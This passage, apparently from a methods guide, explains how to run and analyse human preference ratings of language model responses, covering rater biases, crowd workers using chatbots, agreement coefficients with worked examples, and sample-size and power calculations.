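Length explains only part of raters' preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not separate them from rejected ones. In HREF, always picking the shorter response matched the human verdicts 53.2% of the time, while always picking the longer one matched them 43.1% of the time. HREF's raters tended to favour longer responses for brainstorming and shorter ones for open factual questions. The guidelines may also have influenced the raters, since the first example showed a short answer beating a wordy one.

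Telling raters to ignore length is a poor solution, since the extra content may be what makes a longer response better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge pairs again after reversing which response was longer, but warns that rewriting to a target length can also change quality. A simpler precaution is to report model B's win rate separately for prompts where its response is longer and prompts where it is shorter. If B wins only when its response is longer, readers will know to check what the extra words add.

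A confident tone is more dangerous than length because it can hide mistakes from raters. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or very confidently. They asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, and checked 300 responses themselves.

| Tone of the responses | Factual errors marked by the crowd | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
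| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Very assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found fewer errors as the tone grew more confident, while the researchers found more. The 300 responses covered five styles of writing, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of only two or three responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither the small samples nor this knowledge is likely to explain an elevenfold gap for the most assertive answers.

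The same study found that raters who had first looked for particular errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. Raters should therefore make the overall comparison before checking accuracy if the team wants to know which response users would like, and check accuracy first if it wants the comparison to take mistakes into account.

### What raters have heard about the model

A model's reputation can also change how people rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 Prolific workers and six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each participant first saw a web page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might see a page for GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and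 some funny acronyms.

Before typing anything, the group given the flattering description expected more of the model than the group given the unflattering one. The first group rated how useful and easy to use it would be at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 in the second group, and its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79. These gaps are moderate, at 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations.

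After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people with the flattering description were, on average, using weaker models. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it. However, GPT-5 scored that work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. How people's opinions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and hardly at all on the quality of their work.

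These participants rated a model after working with it, whereas the raters in the example compare two finished responses, so the size of the effect may differ. The precaution still takes little effort. Raters should see "response 1" and "response 2", with no hint that one model is newer. The team should also remove any sentence in which a model names itself or its developer. Morabito and colleagues add that blinding only works if people can't recognise a model from its writing. Asking raters at the end which model they think wrote which response would show how well the blinding worked.

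### Raters who use a language model

A crowd worker can paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its verdict, so the team may unknowingly pay for a model's judgment instead of a human's. MTurk and Prolific forbid this, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, but it happens.

Estimates of how often online participants use AI to answer depend on the platform and the method. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025. They looked for people who copied questions out and pasted long answers in, and also asked participants whether they had used AI. This flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants in one Prolific study did something suspicious, but this is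 closer to an upper limit because copying and pasting can be innocent. When Stanford GSB researchers promised about 800 Prolific users that an admission would not count against them, nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work.

Programs that complete a whole survey without a person seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence* found them in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most looked like old-fashioned scripts. In testing, Prolific's detector caught all 125 agents and flagged none of 124 people. It could still wrongly flag up to about 2% of people, so the rates below 1% may be entirely false alarms. A critic quoted by Retraction Watch objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

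No detection method is reliable by itself. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine survey-taking agents, and no single check caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people best. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 64% of the 44 who said they had seen LLM use counted unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other participants.

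Preventing AI use isn't straightforward either. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody on a Prolific survey that asked people to promise not to use AI, compared with four out of 50 people without the request. That difference could be chance, but the request is easy to add. Blocking copy and paste worked badly on MTurk, where 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions and some apparently got around the block.

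Most of this evidence comes from surveys with written answers. A rater who only clicks "A", "B" or "tie" leaves much less to inspect. The team can record when raters copy text from the page, and can ask them to explain their choice in one sentence on a few prompts. It can also avoid much of the problem by hiring three raters it can talk to.

Keeping chatbots out doesn't by itself produce good ratings. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts with copying and pasting disabled and several bot checks in place. The workers still agreed with human coders less than language models did.

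### When non-experts can no longer judge

Non-experts can't judge correctness when a wrong answer looks as good to them as a right one. This hardly matters for the message and the toast, because the team mostly wants to measure the reader's reaction, but it can reverse the result for medical, legal or technical prompts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that models with higher preference scores on clinical cases tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, and that the preferred responses were longer.

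Giving raters a search engine doesn't ensure that they catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them twice as much for marking errors as for giving an overall score, yet they missed most of the errors. The same pool of workers had passed the attention checks, so attentive raters don't necessarily check facts. Asking about accuracy separately isn't enough either. When Wu and Aji did so, GPT-4's judgements improved significantly but the crowd's did not.

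To test whether its raters can judge accuracy, a team can plant a few fluent responses with known errors. If raters miss most of the errors, the team should hire experts for those prompts or stop making claims about accuracy. Requiring a link or a line of working for each accuracy verdict would also make it harder for raters to skip checking.

Reference answers help raters when a prompt has one right answer. Raters who know that a paint job takes three gallons can check a response in seconds. For open requests, a reference may make raters reward whatever resembles it. Lyu and colleagues hid their human-written answers from the raters but tried showing them to model judges. Showing them to a Llama judge raised its agreement with the raters from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but lowered it from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming. People may not react the same way, but this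 pattern is a reason to give raters references only for prompts with a checkable answer.

A model's explanation is a riskier aid for raters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where a model judge had disagreed with them, and they could see its reasons. Experts in a related field deferred to the model significantly more often than those who knew the exact topic. The explanation is therefore most likely to sway the raters who most need help checking an answer.

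## Measuring how far raters agree

After collecting ratings, the team needs to know whether its raters were judging by the same standard. Researchers usually report an agreement coefficient, a number that equals 1 when raters always agree. Several such coefficients exist, and for the same ratings one can be close to 0 while another is above 0.7.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With three raters, it is the average over the three pairs. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the raters aren't paying attention. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, calculate that two raters who each independently accept 90% of items will agree 82% of the time.

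### Kappa and AC1 on 80 verdicts

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement of two raters for chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same share of accepts and rejects but the two voted independently. If rater 1 accepts a share a₁ of the responses and rater 2 accepts a₂, then

Pe = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form but a different Pe. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this Pe is 2a(1 − a), where a is the average of a₁ and a₂.

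Suppose two of the team's raters decide whether each of model B's 80 responses is acceptable. The table shows two results they could get.

| | Balanced verdicts | Lopsided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 34 | 62 |
| Both reject | 30 | 2 |
| Only rater 1 accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater 2 accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Share that each rater accepts | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Pe for kappa | 50.1% | 78.1% |
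| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Pe for AC1 | 49.9% | 21.9% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

With the lopsided verdicts, chance alone would produce 62.5 agreements on average, and the raters agreed on 64 responses. The excess is 1.5 of the 17.5 agreements possible beyond chance, so kappa is 0.09. Each rater rejected ten responses, but only two responses were rejected by both. Even if they had shared no rejections, they would have agreed on 60 of the 80 responses, or 75%.

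AC1 goes up because Gwet assumes that raters are sure of some verdicts and in effect guess the others at random. Random guessing could produce an even split between accepts and rejects, but a lopsided split suggests that the raters rarely guessed, so AC1 then subtracts much less for chance.

Researchers disagree about which coefficient is misleading here. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe kappa's fall as a paradox and point to AC1's advantages. Vach and Gerke reply that 2a(1 − a) is actually the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each accept 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

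Vach and Gerke have the better argument if the team wants to know which responses fail. In the lopsided case, when one rater rejects a response, the other also rejects it only 20% of the time, and an AC1 of 0.74 doesn't show this. The verdicts are still useful despite the low kappa, because each rater accepted 87.5% of the responses, so their overall acceptance rates are the same.

The team should publish the four counts along with raw agreement and kappa. It should also give the chance that one rater accepts when the other does (89% in the lopsided case) and the chance that one rejects when the other does (20%). With balanced verdicts, these figures are 81% and 79%. AC1 can appear next to kappa but shouldn't replace it.

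In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) also recommends confidence intervals. With 80 responses the intervals are wide, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.77 for the balanced kappa and −0.17 to 0.34 for the lopsided one.

### More raters and other kinds of rating

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more, provided every item has the same number of ratings. For each prompt, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree:

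Pᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of raters and nᵢⱼ is the number who gave prompt i the verdict j. With three raters, Pᵢ is 1 if they all agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if they all differ. Po is the average of Pᵢ over the prompts, and Pe is the sum of the squared share of each verdict.

In the example study, the three raters favored model B in 108 verdicts, favored model A in 72 and called a tie in 60. Suppose they were unanimous on 32 prompts, split two to one on 40 and all differed on 8. Then the observed agreement Po is (32 + 40/3)/80 = 0.567, the agreement expected by chance Pe is 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355, and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.33.

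Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. With squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha allows for missing ratings, so it suits crowd studies in which each worker sees only some items. For two raters and simple categories, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James calls them equivalent. They differ because alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled verdicts, while kappa uses each rater's own rates. In the worked example both raters accept equally often, so alpha is also 0.60 and 0.09.

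The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. For a single rater,

ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(rest))

where V(raters) is variation in how strict raters are. For the mean of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k. Suppose the three variances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The ICC is then 0.50 for a single rater and 0.75 for the mean of three. If strictness doesn't matter because every rater grades both models, the team can leave out V(raters), which gives 0.56 for one rater. James labels these versions ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) and ICC(3,1).

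Studies should therefore state which version they used. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of model judges, nine people scored 300 responses, and the ICC for the mean of all nine was 0.996. The formula implies about 0.965 for one person, which is still remarkably high.

The table below mostly follows James's overview.

| Measure | Suitable ratings | Raters | Allows missing ratings | Main weakness |
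|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two at a time | No | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | No | Hard to interpret when verdicts are lopsided |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades | Two | No | Depends on the credit for near misses |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Three or more | No | Same as Cohen's kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered grades or numbers | Two or more | Yes | Depends on the distance chosen |
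| Gwet's AC1 | Categories | Two or more | Yes | Can be high when raters agree no more than by chance |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Yes | Has several versions with different results |

Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, built into SPSS and other statistics software, cannot give valid confidence intervals. The team can instead draw 80 prompts at random from its own 80, with repeats allowed, recalculate kappa, and do this a few thousand times to see how much kappa varies.

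### What ties do to agreement

Two raters may prefer the same responses and still get a low agreement score because one of them declares more ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two researchers in language technology rank four AI-generated research proposals on each of ten topics. The researchers ranked the proposals separately on five criteria, such as novelty and clarity, and could declare ties. The team turned these rankings into 150 comparisons between its own system and the others.

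The two researchers agreed exactly in only 44% of comparisons. In another 46%, one called a tie and the other had a preference. They preferred opposite proposals in the remaining 10%. One researcher called ties in 30–83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the other in at most 17%. On clarity, they never preferred opposite proposals, but they agreed exactly in only 20% of comparisons.

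The 90% is limited evidence of agreement, because a rater who called every pair a tie would never contradict anyone. The comparisons also come from only ten topics. When Ma and colleagues accounted for this, the 95% interval for exact agreement was 30% to 58%.

Measured agreement can depend heavily on the rule for ties. In an invented example with similar proportions, rater 1 calls 40 of 80 comparisons ties, and rater 2 calls only 6 of them ties.

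| | Rater 2 prefers B | Rater 2 calls a tie | Rater 2 prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers B | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 1 calls a tie | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Rater 1 prefers A | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The next table gives the raw agreement under four rules, along with the result of applying the kappa formula to each.

| How a tie against a preference counts | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
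| As disagreement | 42.5% | 0.20 |
| As half an agreement | 66.3% | 0.28 |
| As agreement | 90.0% | 0.55 |
| Not at all (all pairs with a tie left out) | 78.9% | 0.55 |

Half credit is a reasonable main rule, because a tie is closer to either preference than the two preferences are to each other. This is weighted kappa with three ordered grades. Leaving out the ties measures only whether raters pick the same winner when both pick one, and here it discards 42 of the 80 pairs. The team should also publish how often each rater calls a tie. If the numbers are as far apart as 40 ties and six, the guidelines probably didn't explain well enough when to call one.

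### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters arises because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, had ten participants return after three days and judge the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

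When raters had first called a response "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". It makes sense that weak preferences would be less stable, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance with so few comparisons. The researchers still thought the weak preferences were too inconsistent for testing their model, so they used only the strong ones.

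Raters' self-consistency also depends on the question they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar models' responses are, raters judged some pairs again after a long delay. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the two responses for the repeat, which would have exposed a habit of favouring one side, and the example team should do the same.

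Raters can agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores, so self-consistency is not an upper limit on agreement between raters. In the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective Estonian texts were, and two of them later scored 250 texts again. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than the correlation between either rater's new and old scores. The 250 included texts on which the raters had first differed by more than 50 points, which left plenty of room for their scores to converge. Raters can also change their standards between rounds, and two raters may change them in the same direction.

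Raters may also remember their first answer, which is another weakness of repeats. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a check that needs no repeats. Someone who prefers response A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the share of such triples that follow this rule measures the rater's consistency. This needs at least three responses per prompt, so the example team, with two models, would have to use repeats. Judging 16 pairs again a few days later would take each rater 48 minutes, at three minutes per pair.

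### What low agreement means

Low agreement can come from careless raters, vague guidelines or real differences in taste, and the coefficient alone can't distinguish between these causes. Careless raters need replacing and vague guidelines need rewriting, while differences in taste belong in the results.

Comparing raters two at a time often shows where disagreement comes from. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a round of labelling in which a new rater joined two experienced ones, and exact agreement fell to 0.39 from 0.62 in the round before. The new rater's AC1 with the other two was 0.08 and 0.11. The new rater had found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, and the others in 30.0% and 24.7%. Such a rater may be working carefully but with a much broader idea of stigma, so the researchers should next talk to the rater rather than dismiss them.

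It is much harder to show that a disagreement is a matter of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. They chose the better story on each of five criteria and overall, with no ties allowed. Average raw agreement was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07.

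The researchers attribute this disagreement to differences in taste between careful readers. The students worked at a steady pace, and leaving out any one of them changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. Some students' overall choices followed how engaging and authentic they found the stories, while others gave weight to all the criteria. In the written comments, some readers valued clarity over emotional immediacy and others the reverse.

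This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't prove it. A student who picked a story on a whim and then answered all six questions to match would also look consistent. The researchers mention three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in 60. Asking the students to judge some pairs again a week later would have been a better test, since a real preference should last longer than a whim. The researchers also acknowledge that some votes may have been forced choices between stories the student found equally good.

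Larger datasets provide better evidence that tastes differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of more than 10,000 response pairs each, with three to five raters per pair. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why.

| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
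|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair could have more than one reason. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes, and length and format are the most common reasons in the table. However, they inferred the reasons from the text instead of asking the raters, and their agreement on the reasons was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58–0.59). The share for errors is also large enough to matter, because some of these raters probably missed a mistake rather than expressing a preference.

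In the example study, the team should look at which prompts its raters disagree on. If two raters prefer different messages to the unhappy friend because one is brief and the other warmer, better instructions won't and shouldn't resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about whether a poem with three W lines out of four fails, the guidelines need a rule for such cases. If they disagree about how much paint to buy, at least one of them hasn't done the calculation.

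### One label or all the ratings

Many studies reduce each prompt's ratings to a single label, usually the majority verdict. This is often necessary, because a developer has to choose one model, and testing a model judge is simpler with one correct answer per prompt. A majority vote can also remove isolated rating mistakes.

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and a label could win with two votes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* warns that when agreement is close to chance, the majority mostly reflects who happened to be rating. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the objection to experts and treats their disagreements as part of what researchers should study.

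Single labels can also mislead a model trained on them. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every rating instead of the majority label didn't solve this until the researchers also changed the reward model to predict a range of opinions for each response.

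Keeping every rating risks preserving mistakes as if they were opinions. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. They later reviewed their own and one another's explanations. After the review, many items that had seemed to deserve several labels had only one left, so some of the apparent variety had been error. The example team could make a similar check by asking raters for a one-sentence reason when they disagree.

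The team should publish every rating and calculate a single label where a decision needs one, because nobody can recover the individual votes from a majority label. It should also report how many prompts ended three to nil and how many two to one. Filtering out disputed items before publication is worse than taking a majority vote, because it makes the raters seem to agree more than they did. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to restore them for their study.

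### When one group's agreement doesn't carry over

A team can raise agreement by having its raters discuss difficult cases and settle on rules. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anyone outside the team would share the resulting standard. The title compares such rules to common law, in which courts in different countries build up different precedents.

Six pairs of researchers, each acting as a separate research group, rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-sentence definitions. Groups 1 and 2 rated 50 replies, discussed their differences for half an hour and rated the same replies again, repeating this until their weighted kappa averaged at least 0.7. When they moved on to 50 new replies, agreement fell, then rose again after further discussion. Groups 3 to 6 got new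 replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. Some of the agreement in groups 1 and 2 was therefore specific to replies they had already discussed, so a team should measure agreement on fresh prompts.

Researchers in groups 1 and 2 agreed less with the other group than with their own partner because the two groups' written guidelines defined some criteria differently. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, while group 2 judged it by the reply's length and whether its content was correct. For humanlikeness, group 1 told raters to ignore whether the reply suited the conversation. There was less disagreement about appropriateness because every group defined it in much the same way, as whether the reply made sense in context.

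The guidelines given to raters could change which model looked best. Among ten sources of replies, GPT-3 had the highest average score for information content under group 4's guidelines (4.31) but the second lowest under group 6's (2.56). Group 6 counted the facts in a reply, while group 4 could give a short reply a good score if it suited the conversation.

Each group then gave its guidelines to crowd workers. To qualify, workers had to reach a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial batch. Their agreement with one another on the main task was much lower.

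| Crowd workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using group 1's, one using group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average of groups 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average of groups 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

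Workers mostly agreed more when they used the same guidelines, but the difference was small for appropriateness. Written guidelines also largely failed to preserve the agreement that two researchers had reached through discussion. The experiment may overstate the problem, because Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the starting definitions brief, and only three workers qualified for group 1 and four for group 2. Still, many studies give raters a criterion such as "helpfulness" and leave them to work out the details.

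High agreement in the example study would therefore show that the three raters had learned the team's rules, not that other people would accept those rules. The team should publish its full guidelines, including its decisions on borderline cases. It could also give the guidelines to someone who took no part in the discussions and see how well that person agrees with the trained raters.

### Why fixed thresholds mislead

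In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch published a scale for kappa, in which they labelled 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these limits were arbitrary. Papers often describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" and treat that as proof of good data.

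The label can change with the choice of coefficient. In a study of personality disorder diagnoses, *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate on the scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be substantial. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, since Landis and Koch designed it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. The number of categories also affects kappa, which is why it rose in the *SELF-INSTRUCT* study when the researchers merged four grades into two.

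Small samples make the labels even less useful. The balanced verdicts in the worked example give a kappa of 0.60, just short of "substantial", but the interval from 0.42 to 0.77 covers most of both the "moderate" and "substantial" ranges.

The mix of responses also affects the coefficient. In earlier work, the scale used in the story study had an ICC of 0.60 for averaged ratings, compared with about 0.27 for the average of five readers in the story study. The earlier stories included work by much weaker models, so readers had larger differences in quality to agree on. Adding a few very poor responses can therefore raise the coefficient without making raters any better at telling models A and B apart.

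The agreement a team needs depends on how it will use the ratings. If it plans to reject individual responses on one person's verdict, even a kappa of 0.7 may be too low. A team that only wants to know which model people prefer on average can work with much lower agreement if it collects enough prompts and ratings. Both uses can give wrong results if the raters share a mistake, as they might with the answer about Tanzania's capital.

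## Deciding how many prompts and how many raters

To see whether 80 prompts are enough for the example study, suppose raters must pick a winner, and those who would have called a tie split evenly between the models. Model B then gets 138 of the 240 verdicts, or 57.5%. With three raters per prompt and two options, every prompt has a majority verdict. Suppose B wins 46 of the 80 majority verdicts, also 57.5%.

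### What 46 wins out of 80 show

A different set of 80 prompts would give a different count. The standard error estimates how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one:

standard error = √(0.575 × 0.425 / 80) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 47% to 68%. If many teams ran studies like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

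The interval includes 50%, so B may be no better than A. A sign test leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each prompt would be like a coin toss, and B would win 40 on average, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.25) = 4.5. B would then finish at least six wins above or below 40 about 22% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant only if it is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.22 doesn't mean there is a 22% chance that the models are equal.

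The study may also have missed a real difference. Power is the chance that a study gives a significant result when a difference of a certain size exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Lee gives the standard formula for the number of verdicts a comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a true win rate of 57.5%, δ is 0.075 and n is 7.85 / 0.0225, or about 350 prompts.

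| B's true win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,140 | 4,203 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 57.5% | 349 | 467 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

With 80 prompts, B has to win at least 50 for a significant result. If B's true win rate is 57.5%, this happens only about one time in five, and the observed rate is then at least 62.5%, which is five or more points too high. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant results from small studies tend to overstate the difference in this way. They also advise against calculating a study's power from its own result, because the observed rate may be far from the true one.

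Many human evaluations are too small to detect modest differences. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), studies of automatic summaries typically used 50–100 examples, and 100 examples gave a power of only about 0.20 to detect small differences between systems. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found six with a win rate within 10 points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% power.

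A team shouldn't rely on curated prompts to make up for a small sample. Lee argues that curated sets such as MT-Bench make differences easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt, but in Lee's data the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in the Arena (32.1).

### Why 240 ratings are not 240 independent facts

Each group of three ratings compares the same two responses, so the team would be wrong to put all 240 ratings into the formula as if they were independent. If B happened to write an unusually good toast, all three raters will probably prefer it, and the second and third ratings add little information to the first. Using 240 would lower the standard error to 3.2 points and p to about 0.02, making B's lead look significant.

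The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same prompt. For verdicts with two options, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. Suppose B wins 31 prompts 3–0 and 15 prompts 2–1, while A wins 19 prompts 3–0 and 15 prompts 2–1. Then ρ is about 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the 240 ratings give only as much information as 120 independent ones. The correct standard error for B's share of the verdicts is 4.5 points, which gives an interval from 49% to 66% and a p-value of about 0.10.

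This interval is narrower than the one for majority verdicts, which count a 3–0 vote the same as a 2–1 vote. The team should therefore score each prompt by B's share of its votes. If raters are allowed to choose a tie, each tie counts as half a vote for B.

The same 240 ratings would be more informative if the team spread them over more prompts. The table assumes that ρ is 0.5 and B's true share is 57.5%.

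| Prompts (N) | Ratings per prompt (K) | Worth in independent ratings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 | 160 | 47% |
| 80 | 3 | 120 | 38% |
| 48 | 5 | 80 | 27% |
| 24 | 10 | 44 | 17% |

A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why extra ratings help less and less. Miller derived it for models that answer the same question several times, but it works for repeated ratings too:

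variance of the average = (V(prompts) + V(ratings)/K) / N

V(prompts) is how much people's preference for B varies from prompt to prompt, and V(ratings) is how much ratings of the same prompt vary. Adding prompts reduces both terms in the variance of the estimate, while adding ratings per prompt reduces only the V(ratings) term. With ρ at 0.5, 80 prompts can't give more precision than 160 independent ratings, even with a thousand raters.

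If each model writes only one response per prompt, a response that happens to be unusually good also adds to V(prompts), however many people rate it. The team can reduce this effect by generating a new pair of responses for each rater.

Prompts can overlap as well. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions made up of 250 problems translated into several languages. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one group, the standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made it three times as large. Likewise, translating the team's 80 prompts into Spanish doesn't give it 160 independent prompts.

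### Bootstrapping over prompts and over raters

Bootstrapping, the method of repeated random draws that shows how much kappa varies, also works for a win rate and is useful when the design is too complicated for a simple formula. In each draw of 80 prompts, the team keeps all three ratings of a prompt together and recalculates B's share of the verdicts. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, again about 49% to 66%. If the team drew the 240 ratings one by one instead, it would break up the groups of three, and the interval would again be misleadingly narrow.

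Resampling prompts shows what these three raters might prefer on other prompts. To make a claim about other raters too, the team must also resample the raters, using the same draw of raters for every prompt. Suppose the three chose B on 52, 46 and 40 prompts. A draw that contains the first rater twice and the second once would give B 62.5% on the original prompts. Resampling both prompts and raters widens the interval to about 46–69%. This interval is still only a rough guide, because one draw in nine consists of the same person three times, and three people are too few to show how much raters in general differ.

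More prompts don't solve this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, splits the error in a comparison of models into three parts:

error variance = V(model × prompt)/N + V(model × rater)/R + V(rest)/(N × R)

R is the number of raters, all of whom judge every prompt. V(model × rater) measures how much raters differ in which model they favour overall, and only more raters can reduce its effect. If the three raters happen to like B's style more than most people do, using a thousand prompts will only give a more precise estimate of those three raters' preference.

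### False findings from many tests and early looks

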